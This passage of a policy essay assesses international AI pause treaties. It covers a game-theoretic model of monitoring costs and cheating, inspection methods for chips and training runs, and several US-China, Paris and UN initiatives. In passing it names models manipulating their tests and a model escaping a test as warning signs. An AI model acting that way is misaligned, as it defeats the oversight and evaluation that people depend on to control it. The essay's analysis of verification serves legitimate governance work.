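Gan assumes that monitoring costs each country 27 times m. The agreement is worth 1.5 to each country (2.5 minus 1), so neither will accept a higher monitoring cost. Enough monitoring is possible within that limit only if a country that cheated would need at least 6.9 months to catch up.

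### The clock

Cheating becomes easier as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes computing power doubles every six months. The follower's models stay just as far behind, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and catches up sooner.

| Month of the pause | Months a secret project needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the agreement |
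|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 1.5 |

The cost of monitoring exceeds the value of the agreement from month 18.9, after which the two governments would no longer voluntarily pay for monitoring. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until at least month 31.8. By then less than five months of the planned 36-month pause would remain, too little time for a government that cheated to catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the pause could not start.

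A slow response also shortens the agreement. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. Requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research, and verifying it, would extend cooperation to month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

The leader gets more time if the follower finds it harder to copy. Halving the rate of copying lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5. This is another reason for developers to guard their methods and model files. A treaty that also limited new data centres would presumably lengthen the catch-up time further, but Gan treats the growth of computing power as given.

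Rivals that are nearly equal have less time. A follower that is six months behind the leader but has as much computing power would catch up in 4.4 months. No pause could begin at Gan's cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost.

### What the dates depend on

Gan says there is no evidence to guide the model's values for survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented, so month 18.9 isn't a forecast. The model assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms and that everyone believes their reports. In the model, a country that cheats cannot stop or try again, and the agreement is never renewed, although a chance of renewal might give both countries more reason to comply.

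In the model, being overtaken during the pause also counts as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would pass the paused leader, but the leader would still reach the final stage first, at month 39.6. Cheating is therefore tempting only if a temporary lead is worth having.

A government might find monitoring alarmingly weak even when it is good enough to deter cheating, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. By Gan's formula, reducing that chance to 10% at the start of the pause would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what the agreement is worth.

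Greater danger can make an agreement easier or harder to sustain. The payoffs assume a 40% risk, compared with 80% in the simulated race. When Gan uses the simulated risks instead, a race is so deadly that the leader would rather tolerate a cheat than restart it. A cheat would have nothing to fear until safety research had made racing less deadly, so cooperation would be possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. But with a 25% risk from full-speed development, the agreement is worth so little that it lasts only a few days.

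The specific dates are less robust than the overall trend. In every variation that leaves a country some time to respond, that time shrinks as chips accumulate. A treaty that is easy to enforce in its first month may therefore be unenforceable in its thirtieth, even if neither country has broken it.

### What inspectors could check

Gan takes the quality of inspections as given. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways for governments to gain confidence that others are obeying a ban on certain AI research. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

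Chips and large data centres are the easiest to find. Only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start from their sales records. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a town, and satellites can photograph its cooling equipment. Small or well-hidden sites are harder to find, and Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult problem.

Knowing what the chips are doing is harder. In one proposed method, a developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training and gives inspectors the code and data. The inspectors rerun a randomly chosen short stretch of the training. If the result doesn't match the next saved copy, the developer has misreported the training. Scher expects that checks on chip use will need significant research before anyone can rely on them.

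Research leaves even less trace. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett, which found that researchers developed about half of the new techniques behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, about as many as fit in one server. Scher knows of no way to find every such machine. However, techniques that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a cheat would eventually want a big data centre. Inspectors reviewing the training there could look for undeclared methods.

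For now, people are a better source of information. The pool of researchers who can advance frontier AI is probably in the tens of thousands, and some of them might talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for AI, with asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Interviews and ordinary spying can also be used now. All of these methods become less useful as AI takes over the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

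A treaty on safety processes would also have to cover how laboratories use their own models. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, and a data centre where models do research can look from outside much like one that serves customers. Automatic filters could scan the models' inputs and outputs and alert inspectors only when something looked forbidden. But developers might disguise forbidden work, and the filters would need to cover almost every relevant chip.

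Resident inspectors would learn more, because an inspector who worked in an AI laboratory could see whether engineers followed up on alerts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept its own full-time inspectors at every American nuclear plant since 1978. But governments that refused compulsory foreign reviews of their reactors after Fukushima would probably like resident inspectors even less. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member country, but none ever has.

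| What a country claims | How others could check | How ready the checks are |
|---|---|---|
| It has declared its large data centres | Chip sales, electricity use, satellites, spying | Mostly usable now, but weak against secret sites |
| It trains models only as agreed | Re-running parts of the training, reviewing code | Need more research |
| It does no forbidden research | Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | Usable now, but small projects can stay hidden |
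| It tests and monitors its in-house models | Records, resident inspectors, automatic filters | Inspectors are possible now, filters need work |

Negotiators can choose rules that they are able to verify. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could mostly detect from a distance. They kept underground tests legal because they couldn't agree on inspections. An AI treaty might likewise begin with rules that inspectors can check using physical evidence, such as training only in audited data centres or keeping test machines off the internet, and postpone rules on the quality of a laboratory's monitoring.

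### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is an ambitious scenario for a treaty between the United States and China. As Gan summarises it, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They continue developing AI until it matches top human experts, pause in 2035, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its computing power, and inspectors count chips and audit data centres. Training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is open to view.

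Plan A's pause would last 60 months, over three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. The comparison is loose because Gan's pause begins with less capable models, but the same problem would arise. Plan A would therefore need monitoring that got cheaper or better every year, or a limit on new chips. Its dates are also late for anyone who shares Dario Amodei's fear of what swarms of AI agents could do within a year.

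### Pacts without trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a narrower deal in which the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must slow or pause when one appears, rather than negotiating how fast AI may advance. The signs could include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests, or a sudden jump in the use of computing power. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable, with consequences serious enough that complying is the rational choice.

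This kind of pact should be easier to sign than a pause, because neither country gives up anything at first. It may be harder to keep, because most of the warning signs would appear inside a laboratory, where the developer would see them first and have a reason to play them down. They would also appear just when a lead was becoming most valuable.

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The deal also includes a channel for incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway model for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't require any lab to operate more safely.

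After the November summit in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The pledge also concerns how armies use AI rather than how developers build it.

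Some promises would be hard to believe even with good inspections. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They note that a penalty that seems large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made overwhelmingly strong, and that its leaders may change or want different things once they have such power. America's reversals on the social cost of carbon show how quickly a new president can drop a commitment.

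Patell and Guest are not entirely pessimistic, because China would be unsure whether AI could give the United States decisive power and whether the Americans would abuse it. China might therefore need only some reassurance, and only until it caught up. Its willingness to pause under a treaty may then depend partly on what it expects the United States to do once AI development resumes, which inspecting data centres cannot reveal.

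### The Paris Call

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which a group of governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026, comes closer to addressing laboratory safety. Developers promise to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". The signatories also promise to share information on serious incidents and early signs of serious harm, and governments promise whistleblowers a confidential way to report concerns.

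The Dutch government's page lists nine companies and nine governments as signatories, including France, Britain, Japan and Canada. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted ten companies and six governments. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though Bessent took part in the discussions.

OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, so the declaration covers two of the most important American laboratories even though their government did not sign. But it sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA says it is too weak. Developers promise to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also commit to comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in the United States, where the federal government has set almost none.

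Incident reports could still be useful. If developers told foreign governments promptly when a model escaped from a test, the victims would not have to wait months to find out. The reports would also give governments some evidence, now scarce, about which laboratories were careless.

### The United Nations proposal

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked all member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks that includes independent oversight. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reports that countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements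 for oversight. The next day he told the Security Council that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

A pact between the United States and China could neglect the safety of countries without a frontier laboratory, but the UN gives those countries a voice. The Barbados summit also showed what poorer countries may ask for in return. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build and use AI on its own terms.

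A year is very little time to reach a binding agreement among more than 190 countries. Even the weak Convention on Nuclear Safety took eight years. The United States and China can each veto any Security Council resolution that would enforce a framework. The UN may do better at writing a common standard and incident form, which a smaller treaty could then adopt.

| Route | Do the US and China take part? | Penalty for breaking it | How others would find out |
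|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Yes, in the scenario | The other country can restart | Chip counts, audits, open research |
| Wagman's pact | Yes, if they accept it | To be agreed | Agreed warning signs |
| US-China dialogue | Yes | None announced | Incident channel |
| Paris Call | No, but OpenAI and Anthropic signed | None | Incident reports, some outside evaluation |
| UN framework | Invited, as members | Undecided | Independent oversight, if states agree |

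### Does international law already require regulation?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Under the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious and irreversible harm. Human rights law also requires states to take active steps to protect life. They conclude that the two together oblige governments to reduce the risk of extinction even though nobody knows how large it is.

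The idea that a state is responsible for dangerous activity on its soil has older support. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, that had damaged land across the border in Washington State. The case resembles the example of the steel mill near a border. But the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious damage, which nobody can produce for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

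The argument from precaution is open to dispute because, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge, lawyers still debate the principle's exact scope. In the WTO dispute over hormone-treated beef, the United States argued that precaution was an approach rather than a rule of international law, and the appeal judges declined to settle the question.

The duty to protect life has a gap that matters for free-riding. China signed the main human rights treaty on the subject, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, in 1998 but has never ratified it. The United States has ratified it, but has long maintained that it protects only people on American territory. On that reading, the American government owes no duty under the covenant to foreigners abroad whom an American laboratory endangers.

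Even a duty that everyone accepted would not specify whether a government must require two weeks of testing or ten. The International Court of Justice also could not readily enforce it, since neither the United States nor China accepts the court's general jurisdiction. A recognised duty could still help in smaller ways. A citizen might cite it in a national court, and a country that restricted trade with careless laboratories could use it to defend the restrictions.

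### Objections to a treaty

A treaty's inspections might endanger the country being inspected. Gan counts only the money they cost, but cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who learns enough about a Chinese data centre to confirm that it is idle might also learn how to sabotage it. Scher suggests automatic code reviews that would report only whether a rule had been broken, though both governments would then have to trust the software.

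Scher also warns that governments could misuse verification to repress people or suppress legitimate research. A state that can read the requests made to every large AI system has a powerful tool for watching its citizens. One reason to start with whistleblower schemes is that they carry much less of this risk than filters do.

Some people doubt that the United States and China will sign a treaty unless a disaster happens first. Experience in other industries gives this view a good deal of support, since the nuclear convention, the Basel Committee and the tanker rules each followed a disaster or a collapse. The hacking incidents of 2026 were much smaller, and so far they have led to voluntary promises and an agreement to talk.

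A near miss can be enough to bring states to an agreement. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two superpowers had set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow and signed the ban on most nuclear tests. The Montreal Protocol followed the discovery of the hole in the ozone layer, before anyone could identify its victims.

Waiting is also riskier with AI than it was with tankers. Congress could learn from an oil spill and pass a law the following year, but a loss of control over AI might leave nobody able to pass one. A milder crisis could make agreement harder if each country blamed the other for it. If Gan is right about the timing, countries that begin a pause later will also have more chips and less time to catch anyone who cheats.

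Even if countries will agree to a treaty only after a crisis, there is reason to fund better inspection methods now. Negotiators of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty could ban the nuclear tests they already knew how to detect. If a crisis led to AI treaty talks tomorrow, negotiators could agree to have inspectors count chips, but the inspectors would not yet have a reliable way to check what those chips were doing.
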